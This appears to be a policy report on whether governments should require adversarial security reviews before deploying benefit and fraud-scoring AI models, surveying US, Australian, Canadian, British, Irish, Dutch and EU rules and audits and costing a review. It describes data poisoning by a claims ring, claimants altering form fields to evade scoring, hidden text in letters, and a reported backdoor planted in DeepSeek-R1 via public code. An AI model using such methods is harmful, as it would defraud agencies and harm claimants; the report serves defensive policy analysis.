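The most detailed American proposal on attacks against ordinary scoring models is the overlay NIST outlined in January 2026. It assumes the agency already has in place the moderate baseline, NIST's standard controls for systems whose failure would do moderate harm.

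This assumption affects how much protection an agency has today. Only one of the three controls most relevant to a pre-deployment review is in the moderate baseline.

| Control | In the moderate baseline | What the outline adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analysis | No | Developers keep track of threats and of weaknesses in the model, data and tools, from development to deployment |
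| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | The organisation does not deploy a model that falls short of its own metrics |
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Automated tools look for attempts at poisoning and evasion |

SI-04(02) is the only one of the three that mentions both attacks, but it concerns monitoring. A tool that monitors the data and submitted claims might catch a ring during an attack, but it does not replace testing a copy of the model before deployment.

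SA-15(01) resembles a deployment gate, because NIST writes that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet its metrics. The organisation chooses those metrics, which can include resilience against known types of attack. The invented agency could satisfy the wording by requiring that no more than 6% of altered claims get past the model, as in the earlier calculation, or by requiring 90% accuracy and ignoring attacks altogether.

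SA-11(02) would help with purchased models. NIST assumes that threat-modelling methods will be consistent whether the agency, another part of the organisation or an outside supplier develops the system. M-25-21 accepts weaker tests when the agency has no access to the model, but under the overlay the agency would need a supplier willing to analyse threats as thoroughly as the agency's own developers would.

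Another control, RA-05, covers vulnerability scanning. NIST proposes that organisations scan when they deploy a system and again after significant changes to the model or the data pipeline, which could well include an annual retraining. But the guidance is mostly about weaknesses in software libraries and model files, and a scanner that looks for those would not find 21 flipped labels.

NIST put nearly all of this material in the discussion that accompanies each control rather than in the control's formal requirement. The discussion explains how to apply the control, so an assessor could use it to ask about poisoning but would struggle to fail an agency for ignoring that guidance. NIST also lets each organisation apply the controls as it sees fit. A department could make the overlay compulsory for its own systems, and OMB could do so for the whole government.

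The outline is incomplete in other ways. Its two worked examples cover equipment maintenance and recruitment, but not benefits. NIST lists dozens more controls it may add, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. It has also asked whether the moderate baseline is the right starting point.

NIST planned to publish a full draft for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 2 December 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest version and had no new date for the draft. NIST had renamed the project in October to comply with the executive order.

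### A stricter rule for the military

Congress has been more specific about the armed forces. Section 1512 became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the secretary of defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide security policy for AI and machine learning. The policy must cover protection against threats including prompt injection, model tampering, attacks through suppliers and malicious code hidden in saved model files. It must also set standards for testing and auditing systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

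The US Congress did not name data poisoning in the law's list. Model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "corruption" could all include it, but a policy that dealt only with altered model files might also satisfy the law. The list also omits evasion in which somebody adjusts ordinary facts on a form. These omissions suggest that the list reflects more concern about language models and downloaded software than about models that score rows of data.

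The law also acts indirectly, by requiring the secretary to write a policy that determines what each military unit has to test. The secretary had to report to Congress on current practice and security gaps by the end of August 2026, which gives legislators a chance to object if the policy is weak. No similar law requires the agencies that pay benefits to have such a policy or report on one.

### Australia, Canada and Britain

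Australia has the clearest list of attacks in any of the standards for government agencies, but the list is in a recommended ("should") criterion. Three of the four criteria in Statement 28 are compulsory for an agency that wants to meet the standard. They require testing the system's speed and use of computing power, its safety measures with faults and with incorrect or harmful inputs, and its reliability under extreme conditions. The fourth, Criterion 104, recommends red teaming and gives examples of attacks before, during and after training, including poisoned datasets, backdoors and evasion.

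The compulsory tests would catch some of the attacks described above. Testing with incorrect inputs should reveal whether a form accepts a monthly amount that doesn't match the hours and hourly rate, but it would not reveal the effect of an older bank account or a telephone call.

Criterion 104 of the Australian Government's *AI technical standard* is a recommendation, and its list of attacks appears only in the notes. According to the standard's introduction, notes are not mandatory unless otherwise specified. An agency could therefore run a red-team exercise against its privacy controls alone and still claim to have followed the criterion. The standard's mandatory parts apply in full only to agencies that adopt it, and for pilots the whole standard is guidance.

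An agency that adopts the standard remains accountable for a supplier's work, so it cannot avoid its duties by buying a system. It is less clear which benefits systems the standard covers, because it includes AI for "administrative decision-making" but lists "automated decision-making" as out of scope. A fraud model that refers claims to an official seems to be covered, but a system that approved or refused claims by itself might not be, even though an attacker would face fewer obstacles.

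Canada's directive binds most federal departments and covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before launching such a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Systems at the higher levels need more safeguards, including a review by outside or independent experts. The department must also test its data for unintended bias and assess security risks under the government's general security policy. The directive does not mention data poisoning, though an expert reviewer could ask about it. If a department does not comply, the Treasury Board can apply measures available under Canada's financial administration law.

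In Britain, central government departments must follow *Secure by Design*, which requires them to manage security risks throughout the life of a digital service. The policy covers benefit models like any other software, but does not name attacks on machine learning. The *AI Playbook*, which is not binding, names data poisoning and prompt injection as threats specific to AI and refers departments back to *Secure by Design* for how to deal with security. A department that followed both documents conscientiously would consider poisoning, but it could comply with the binding policy without ever testing for it.

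The British code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is worded more strictly, but it is voluntary. Under the code, developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and "shall" test a system before releasing or deploying it. The code recommends that the threat analysis include data poisoning. An organisation has to meet the "shall" provisions only if it wants to claim that it follows the code.

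ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, which makes it easier to use in contracts. A benefits agency that cannot inspect its supplier's model could require the supplier to meet the standard. Failing to test would then breach the contract, even though no law required the test.

### The European Union's duty from December 2027

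Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, attacks on pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. This would cover both the ring's 400 truthful claims and the claimant who changes two fields to avoid investigation.

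The article requires protection but does not specify a test. Article 9 separately requires providers to test high-risk systems so that they can choose suitable measures against risk, and providers must document both the testing and their security measures. A provider that had never tested for poisoning would find it hard to explain why its protection was adequate. It might still rely on the phrase "where appropriate" to argue that a measure was not appropriate for its system.

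Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A model that ranks applicants for help clearly belongs there. A fraud model's status is less certain, because it may only select claims for an official to check. This question doesn't arise under M-25-21, which lists fraud detection by name.

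An agency's duties also depend on whether it counts as the provider. An agency that builds a model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider and must comply with Article 15 itself. One that buys a finished system mainly has to use it as instructed, monitor it and assess its effects on fundamental rights. It can become the provider if it changes the system substantially, which might happen if it retrains the model on its own claims in a way the supplier had not planned for.

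For most benefit systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before deployment. National authorities can investigate later and order corrections. Investigators will have the provider's documents, but they may see only the attacks that the provider thought of.

The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but a later amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have longer for high-risk systems already in use. The Act's original transition rules give them until August 2030 to make those systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

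## What reviews cover in practice

None of the American, British or Irish rules described so far requires a benefits agency to publish whether it has tested a model against poisoning. Evidence about what agencies do comes from public AI inventories, auditors and journalists. If no test appears in these sources, the agency may not have run one, or it may have run one and published nothing.

### The April 2026 deadline

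US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about their progress (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Some had finished, while others had reclassified systems or were still working on the requirements. Five departments, including Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, neither answered nor posted an updated inventory, so outsiders could not check whether they had done the work.

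The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed both the monitoring and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for two high-impact uses, so it is unclear whether one existed.

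Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records-management system. Energy also reported one of the few waivers. The department's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver.

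An agency that keeps a system out of the high-impact category also avoids the nine questions. Agencies across the government decided that 110 of the uses they listed were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. If the invented agency used this argument for its fraud model, the public would learn nothing about how it had tested the model.

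### What the inventories ask

The nine questions come from OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which lists every field an agency may have to complete. One is whether the agency has tested the system before deployment, and another is whether it monitors for harm to the system's performance and security. The rest cover topics such as the impact assessment, staff training and appeals. Elsewhere in the inventory, agencies state whether the system has an authorization to operate and describe the data used to train or evaluate it.

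No field covers data poisoning, adversarial inputs, red teaming or the provenance of training data. The question about testing is multiple choice, so an agency that measured accuracy on a few hundred old claims can give the same answer as one that spent six months attacking a copy of its model. An agency could describe attack tests in a free-text field, such as the one where it explains how it identified the potential impacts, so some entries may mention them.

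Agencies have to answer the nine questions only for fully deployed high-impact systems. An agency that is still building or piloting a fraud model can leave them blank, so the public may not learn whether the agency tested the model until after it has started to affect claims.

This rule also makes the totals easy to misread. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's consolidated 2025 file, counts 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of them and testing in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. But roughly 125 of the missing answers could belong to VA systems that did not yet have to answer, because only about 90 of VA's 215 high-impact systems were in use. The consolidated file may also lack some changes agencies have made to their own inventories since the original submissions.

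Agencies that pay or fund benefits differ widely in how many of their systems they classify as high-impact. According to AI Analytics, the Social Security Administration has nine high-impact uses out of 33, the Department of Agriculture, which oversees food stamps, has four out of 162, and HHS, which funds Medicaid, has two out of 447. The Department of Labor, which oversees unemployment insurance, lists one, a tool that removes personal information from text. FedScoop reported that Wirtschafter considered the HHS inventory one of the more detailed, though its small number of high-impact uses has drawn questions.

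Agencies also publish in different forms. The Department of Labor page has a table that gives each use's name, description and status, and whether it is high-impact. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* links to a downloadable inventory, a strategy and a compliance plan. The inventory file on the USDA page dates from January 2026, before the deadline for the minimum practices.

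The entry for a VA benefit claims tool is relatively informative. The tool uses a veteran's existing records to fill in parts of a form about exposure to toxic substances, and a claims processor completes the form. According to Military Times, VA reports that the tool has an accuracy of 98.12% and has helped fill in more than 181,000 forms. If the percentage refers to whole forms, about 3,400 contained a mistake. The accuracy figure does not separate mistakes that helped veterans from those that hurt them, or measure whether someone could cause a mistake on purpose, for example by getting a misleading document into the file.

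Inventories can also become less informative even when the work behind them stays the same. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA described its risk management in less detail in 2025 than in 2024. She said that VA might still be taking the same precautions, but that the missing detail made her less confident in them.

### What American auditors found

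Auditors can ask for evidence to support the inventory an agency fills in itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described its approach to Military Times as "Show me, don't just tell me." In a September 2025 statement on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), GAO noted that VA had not yet carried out a recommendation to update its AI inventory. VA also had not finished carrying out 26 recommendations about managing its information technology.

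The Department of Agriculture's inspector general reviewed the department's inventory for fiscal year 2024 and warned that its AI could lack critical security controls (USDA OIG, 2026). The inspector general recommended a process to ensure that every AI technology gets a risk assessment, a decision on whether to authorize its operation, and an analysis of its effects before the department allows it on the network. This suggests that the department could not count on ordinary security checks taking place, let alone tests for poisoned data. The warning is about potential problems across the department and does not establish that any particular system had been compromised.

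VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) treats clinicians' use of these tools as high-impact, so VA has to test them beforehand and provide human oversight. One of the department's AI leaders told VA OIG's inspectors that staff had interpreted OMB's guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", according to U.S. Medicine. The review concerned patient safety and did not cover benefit claims, so it is at most indirect evidence about how VA tests a fraud model.

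VA reviews the security of AI pilots before it starts them. The reviews check that the pilots are protected from cyber threats and can safeguard veterans' sensitive data, according to GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. That description could fit either a conventional review of encryption and user accounts or a review that includes attacks on the model. Without a list of the tests, an outsider cannot tell which kind VA carries out.

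### Ireland's survey of 12 officials

For its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed existing standards, interviewed officials and sent an online survey about AI security to 77 representatives of public bodies. Twelve (16%) replied, from eight government departments and four agencies.

Nine of the 12 respondents said their organisation had AI policies and some basic security controls. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. They also chose to answer the survey, and officials whose organisations had done nothing about AI security may have been less inclined to do so.

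The centre asked how worried respondents were about several risks. Half were very concerned about AI suppliers. Two were very concerned about model poisoning, seven were somewhat concerned, two were not concerned and one did not know. The centre uses "model poisoning" to mean directly altering a model's internal settings, which requires access to the model. The published results do not include poisoned training data or claimants who adjust their answers to mislead a scoring model, the attacks that outsiders could most easily attempt against a benefit system.

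These answers show how worried respondents were, but the survey results do not record which tests anyone had run before deployment. The closest finding about practice is that few organisations had monitoring designed specifically for AI, which is based on the survey and interviews together. Seven of the 12 respondents planned to pilot new AI tools within a year, but only three planned to introduce new security controls.

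NCSC-IE describes nine main types of threat, including prompt injection, data poisoning and attacks through suppliers, but does not rank them. Its example of data poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users flooded it with abuse, and Microsoft took it offline after it began to post offensive messages. Like the ring with its 400 truthful claims, Tay's attackers used the same public channel as everyone else. The damage to Tay was obvious within a day, though, whereas the agency would see only a lower score for one care provider.

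One of the centre's invented scenarios comes closer to benefit fraud. In it, a criminal exploits a flaw in a platform that runs AI agents for a tax authority, then makes the agents bypass fraud checks and pay false refunds. This is an intrusion, so conventional security controls could help prevent it. The scenario does not cover a taxpayer who gets past the fraud check through the ordinary form.

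NCSC-IE's companion guidance, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, is more specific about testing. It asks public bodies whether they have protected their training data against poisoning and whether their test plan includes adversarial tests, such as prompt injection, where relevant. It also asks whether a red team or an independent third party has checked the system, and whether staff will retest it after the model or data changes. Officials are supposed to set the criteria for deployment before testing starts and formally sign off the results.

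An agency that could answer yes to all of these questions would have done much of what an adversarial security review requires. The guidelines are advisory, though, and neither of their two worked examples scores claims. One is a writing assistant for staff, and the other is a chatbot that answers questions about entitlements but does not decide them. Staff using the writing assistant may upload only documents they have inspected in full, because hidden text could contain instructions for the model. That precaution is practical for an official summarising one report, but it would defeat the purpose of a system that reads thousands of claimants' letters.

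### Audits of systems in use

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine algorithms used by government bodies. It examined governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, and considered ethics throughout. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses, including risks of bias and unauthorised access. The access findings are also relevant to poisoning, though an access check would miss the ring's truthful claims.

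In 2024 the same court surveyed AI use across central government. Organisations reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of those they were using. The survey did not retest the original nine, so it cannot show whether those had improved.

Rotterdam's welfare model has had unusually close outside scrutiny. The city used it until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and the city's audit office warned that year that the results could be biased. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model, which used 315 facts about each person and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. They changed one fact at a time and recorded how the risk score changed. In 2023 they reported that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

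Technically, this is very close to a test for adversarial inputs. The journalists wanted to know which characteristics counted against people, while a security reviewer with the same access would look for the easiest changes that avoided an investigation. Age and sex would not help an attacker. Some of the other inputs were caseworkers' impressions of a person, which a corrupt official could have altered.

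Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's problems with a simpler model called Smart Check, which used 15 characteristics to select welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, so the developers gave some past cases more weight in training. The adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead when the city tried it on real applications in 2023, and the city abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published this history in 2025.

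The Amsterdam pilot revealed an error that tests on past cases had missed, which is a good argument for trying a model on new claims before full use. The pilot tested accuracy and fairness, and no participant was trying to deceive the model. The correction for bias could also have affected security. If training gives some past cases more weight, an attacker needs fewer false records of that kind to change the result, so a reviewer should repeat any poisoning test after such a correction.

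The effectiveness and fairness results that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published for its advances model do not measure how the model performs under attack. Because DWP keeps the details of its data secret, outsiders cannot judge how easily someone could poison the data or know whether DWP has examined this risk.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Agencies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of attack tests secret. If the invented agency published the two easy changes that bring a claim below its threshold, fraudsters could use them. Even a list of failed attacks could save an attacker time. Fairness results are less useful to criminals, and campaigners and equality law put more pressure on agencies to release them. Published records would therefore contain more fairness tests than security tests even if agencies ran both equally often.

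A simple calculation indicates how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose ten agencies have tested their fraud models against attack, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it in public. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each had a 50% chance of mentioning it, complete silence would occur only about once in 1,000 times. Silence is thus weak evidence about tests that agencies usually conceal and much stronger evidence about those they usually publish. (The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often agencies disclose such tests.)

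Secrecy also makes favourable claims hard to assess. An agency can truthfully announce that its model passed a security review, but readers cannot tell whether the review covered poisoning unless they know which attackers the reviewers considered and what they assumed those attackers could change. An inspector general with access to confidential files could check this, but the public would still depend on the inspector having asked whether poisoning was covered.

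OMB lets agencies leave out specific details that they cannot lawfully or properly release, but they must publish the rest of the inventory entry, and they may not withhold information to avoid embarrassment or conceal a mistake. The inventories already show whether a system has an authorization to operate, but not the weaknesses that reviewers found. A field for adversarial testing could similarly give the date, the tester and the general type of attack.

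### Which checks appear in public records

The matrix below draws on the inventory fields, auditors' reports and assessments of individual systems. "Common" means the check appears regularly in these sources, and "occasional" means only some of them cover it. "Not found" means no inventory field covers the check and none of the assessments described above reports a result for it, though some agencies may still have carried it out.

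| Check | Public evidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or effectiveness | Common | VA's form-filling tool; DWP's advances model; Amsterdam's pilot |
| Fairness between groups | Common for fraud models | DWP, Rotterdam and Amsterdam |
| Privacy | Common | US inventory fields; the Dutch audit of nine algorithms |
| System authorisation or access control | Common as a question, occasional as a finding | US inventory fields; USDA OIG; the Dutch audit |
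| Independent review | Occasional | A US compliance field, with NASA's review unfinished; outside audits in the Netherlands |
| Provenance of training data | Occasional and partial | US agencies describe the data, but no field asks who has changed it |
| Prompt injection | Not found as a test result | NCSC-IE recommends testing for it |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Not found as a test result | NCSC-IE recommends protecting training data against it |
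| Altered claims designed to mislead a scoring model | Not found | The Rotterdam analysis used a similar method to study fairness |
| New attack tests after retraining | Not found as a test result | NCSC-IE recommends testing again after changes |

Official guidance in several countries already names most of these attacks, so lack of awareness can explain only part of the gap in the last four rows. Another likely cause is a shortage of people who can run the tests. Half of the Irish respondents said they had trouble finding staff with the skills to use AI securely. Testing an attack on a fraud model requires someone who understands both machine learning and how people cheat on claims.

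## The case for making the review a condition of deployment, and the objections

Public records contain almost no attack tests on benefit models. To change this, a government could make the adversarial security review a deployment gate, which an agency must pass before it uses a model on real cases. The argument for such a gate has six premises.

1. People with a motive can attack benefit models.
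2. A successful attack does harm that is large or hard to reverse.
3. Accuracy tests and system authorisation miss these attacks.
4. The available tests reveal enough to change an agency's decisions.
5. Agencies skip tests that are only recommended.
6. The review costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

If all six premises are true, a government should forbid agencies to use a benefit model on real cases until it has passed the review. Most of the premises are reasons to review a model whether or not a review is required, and only the claim that agencies skip recommended tests is a reason to require one. The premises about motive and harm can partly make up for each other, since even a rare attack may justify a review if it would do great harm. But if no test result could change the agency's decision, the review would waste money however great the danger.

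Another premise of the argument is that it is better to find a weakness before launch than afterwards. This is plausible, because an agency can easily drop a field or redesign a form while nobody depends on the system. A year after launch, an attacker's records may be in the training data, and the staff who used to check claims by hand may have left.

### Motive and harm

One objection is that attacks on the model may be too rare to matter, because a fraudster can forge a payslip without knowing anything about machine learning. Comiter (2019) answered a similar objection in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, by pointing to deepfake videos. The method behind them was very sophisticated, but amateurs used it widely once it was available in a simple app. He expected the same to happen with attacks on AI.

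Seven years later, researchers still report no large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model. Comiter's scenario also relies on a stolen dataset or a system that the attacker can query freely, and a claimant normally has neither. A better answer to the objection is that the most plausible attacks, which are trial and error and hidden text in letters, take little effort and work alongside forged papers. The objection is therefore a reason to test for simple attacks first.

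Poisoning of language models has a stronger precedent. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a backdoor that a lone researcher planted in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The researcher altered text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek later collected it as training data. The case is relevant to an agency that builds a document reader on an outside model, but much less relevant to a claims table, which nobody can edit from the open web.

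The harm from an attack may also be smaller than it looks. Comiter concludes that an attack on a social network's filter for extremist content would at worst make the filter useless, which is no worse than having no filter. The same reasoning applies to a fraud model that only adds checks. DWP's advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, so if fraudsters had defeated it completely, the department would have lost at most those direct savings, as long as its other controls stayed in place.

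That limit disappears if the agency has cut manual checks because it trusts the model. It also doesn't apply when an attack raises the scores of honest people, or when a document reader enters false hours in a case record and the agency pays for them.

Human review and appeals catch some of these errors, but unevenly. Claimants can appeal when the agency wrongly refuses them, so appeals can correct wrongful refusals caused by an attack. Appeals will not reveal an attack that lets irregular claims through, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

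Even honest claimants may get redress only after serious harm. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Michigan system that falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Those accused lost benefits, and some reported fines of up to $100,000. No attacker caused those errors, but an attacker who poisoned a model against one group could produce the same false accusations.

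Reviewers may also defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. Crovitz and colleagues warn that this gets worse as people have to approve more of an AI agent's actions. DWP hides the score from caseworkers, which avoids part of the problem but doesn't help with claims the model never sends them.

### What the tests add

An agency might accept that its system authorisation overlooks poisoning and propose adding a few controls, as NIST's draft overlay does. This would be simpler than a separate review but might achieve less. Under the US law on federal information security, Pahlka (2024) explains in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, software teams are supposed to choose the relevant controls from about 300. In practice, she writes, they routinely have to implement all of them, which can add months or years and leaves less time for testing. If poisoning became one more item on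 that list, an official could tick it off without anyone testing the model by attacking it.

Officials may read a clean result from a separate review as proof of safety, although it covers only the attacks the testers tried. Supporters can reply that failures are more informative than passes. When reviewers at the invented agency got 40% of flagged irregular claims past the model, the agency learned that it should rely less on the telephone field, even if other weaknesses remained.

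The tests can change decisions about adversarial inputs and about what a document reader is allowed to do. They can also measure how many records someone would have to add to hide a care provider. They are much weaker at detecting a backdoor that somebody has already planted. A sensible review requirement would let a failed test stop deployment and require the official who signs a pass to state the limits of the review.

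Retraining is a more serious problem if the review is required only once. If the ring files its 400 truthful claims after the agency passes its review, they shape a model that the review never covered. The agency would have to treat each retrained model as a new deployment, but it would not have to repeat the whole review. It could rerun the stored attacks and have an official examine any group of claims that has moved across the threshold.

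### Whether a duty produces tests or paperwork

The United States recently dropped a software security requirement on the ground that it produced paperwork. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that, under the Biden administration, federal agencies had to obtain a signed standard form from the makers of certain software, vouching for their own security, before using it. OMB's director, Vought (2026), cancelled the requirement in January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and told agencies to set requirements that match their own risks.

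Vought gives no figures for the burden or for any effect on security, so his memorandum is better evidence of OMB's policy than of how well the form worked. An agency that hasn't done the work can also produce a signed statement more easily than a test result. If an agency has to report that 18 of 300 altered claims got past its model, an auditor can ask to see the claims, but the auditor would have nothing to check if the agency only had to state that it "considered adversarial risks."

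The April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI produced both real changes and avoidance. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards, while other agencies reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied. The rule was binding, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, but some still missed the deadline.

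The premise that agencies skip tests that are only recommended is the least well supported of the six. Public records contain no results from such tests, but agencies have reasons to keep the results secret. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because an agency that already attacks its own models could submit the results it has, and a requirement would add little work.

Pahlka points out that government software needs approval from several layers of officials, most of whom cannot judge the technical question. Any of them can stop it, and refusing is safer for them than approving. A mandatory review could therefore block useful systems without improving the tests. Naming one official to decide, with a deadline and access to a tester, would reduce that risk.

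### Costs to testers and claimants

People who can test a fraud model could instead fix weak passwords, check suppliers or improve the detection of forged documents. Since many AI security incidents come from neglect of ordinary security, an agency whose former staff still have working accounts should deal with those accounts first. This argument is about what to do first, so it is weaker once the basic controls work.

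Delay can hurt claimants when the new system would help them. Martin and colleagues point out that the existing process is often poor. American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60% when applications surged. Nearly half of food-stamp denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice, and AI was not the cause. If a document reader would speed up payments, each month of review keeps people in the slower system. Claimants lose less when the agency postpones a fraud model, because the model is mainly meant to select people for extra checks.

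Defences can burden claimants more than the review does. In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration began holding telephone benefit claims for three days to check for fraud. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) describes an internal document showing that two of more than 110,000 claims were likely to be fraudulent and that retirement claims were taking 25% longer to process. If every claim was held for the full three days, claimants waited a total of about 165,000 days for each likely fraud found.

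The agency then dropped the hold, as Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported. A spokesperson told AARP that the agency would refine its algorithm to flag only the most probable cases. The hold may have deterred some fraudsters, who would not be included in the count of two. Still, the episode is a reason to measure a threat before applying a defence to everyone. Unlike the hold, a review done on a copy of the model does not delay individual claims.

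Security can also conflict with openness. Comiter observes that people often check whether a system is fair by examining published data, models and methods, and that publishing these makes attacks easier. The analysis of Rotterdam's welfare model depended on this kind of access. Comiter suggests letting a trusted third party audit such systems in private. This would protect the scoring rule, but the public would have to rely on the auditor, and a claimant who appeals would still need to know which facts counted against her.

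### When the review pays for itself

Whether the cost of a review is proportionate depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a full review of the invented agency's model costs £90,000 in staff and testers, and delaying the launch by a month costs another £30,000. Without the review, an attacker might hide one care provider from the investigators. If that provider billed for eight undelivered hours of care a week for each of forty clients, at £8,320 a year per client, and nobody noticed for three years, the loss would be 40 × £8,320 × 3, or £998,400.

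Suppose also that the review would prevent half of this loss on average, because testers miss some weaknesses and the agency doesn't fix everything they find. Let *C* be the cost of the review, *M* the money lost in a successful attack and *e* the share of the loss that the review prevents. The review pays for itself if the probability of such an attack over the three years is higher than

*p* = *C*/(*e* × *M*) = £120,000/(0.5 × £998,400) ≈ 24%.

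This is equivalent to about 9% a year. The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes. All the figures are invented.

| Version of the example | Cost of review | Loss from attack | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £120,000 | £998,400 | 50% | 24% |
| Random checks expose the fraud after one year | £120,000 | £332,800 | 50% | 72% |
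| The method spreads to 400 claims | £120,000 | £9,984,000 | 50% | 2.4% |
| The review prevents little | £120,000 | £998,400 | 10% | It never pays |
| Short test of simple attacks only | £20,000 | £998,400 | 25% | 8% |

Nobody has measured the probability of a successful attack. An official who ordered the full review for one provider's sake would have to believe that about a quarter of such models are successfully attacked within three years, which is hard to defend when no case has been publicly confirmed. A break-even probability of 2.4% is much easier to accept, particularly for a document reader, because hidden wording written by one person can work in hundreds of letters.

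In this example, the short test is better value than the full review. The full review costs £100,000 more and prevents another quarter of the loss, so the extra work pays for itself only if the probability is above 40%. If the method could spread to 400 claims, that threshold falls to 4%. An agency can therefore justify the short test for many systems but the full review for only a few.

These figures leave out the effect of new defences on honest claimants. The agency's 20% threshold implies that a needless investigation does a quarter as much harm as a justified one prevents. If a justified investigation prevents a loss of £8,320, a needless one counts as a loss of £2,080. The defended model described earlier sent 100 more honest claimants to an investigator for every 10,000 claims. At 100,000 claims a year, that would be 3,000 extra needless investigations over three years, equivalent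 to a loss of £6.24 million.

That is more than six times what the ring would steal, so the defence would not be worth using against this ring alone, even if the attack were certain. Having an official examine groups that cross the threshold would address the same weakness with far fewer needless investigations. The review can be worth paying for even when the agency should reject the strongest defence its testers propose.

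### Who wants what

Comiter comes closest to proposing a mandatory review before every deployment. He would make security compliance compulsory for government uses of AI and a condition of selling AI to the government, with waivers where a successful attack would have no effect. Before building a system, an agency would ask what value it adds, how easy it is to attack, what damage an attack would do, what would be lost by not using the system and whether there are alternatives. But he expects reasonable efforts, not complete protection, and treats red teaming as optional, so an agency could comply without measuring how many attacks succeed.

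Crovitz and colleagues argue that security standards would speed up the use of AI agents, because agencies now hold back for fear of attacks. They want Congress to set minimum standards for large developers and the Department of War to make protection against poisoning a condition of its contracts. For agencies and companies that deploy agents, they mostly recommend voluntary guidance. CNAS (2026), another think tank, similarly warns that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach. This obstacle is plausible, but neither source shows that agencies with stricter standards adopted AI sooner. Both also discuss AI agents, not models that score claims.

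Some critics of heavy procedure do not want fewer tests. The R Street Institute's priorities for AI agents include voluntary guidelines for each sector. Pahlka accepts that government use of AI needs constraints, but thinks skilled staff matter more than rules. Martin and colleagues object to applying one set of safeguards to every use of AI in benefits. They cite *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, for the principle that legal process should fit the risk. They support pilots, regular monitoring and closer scrutiny of more autonomous systems.

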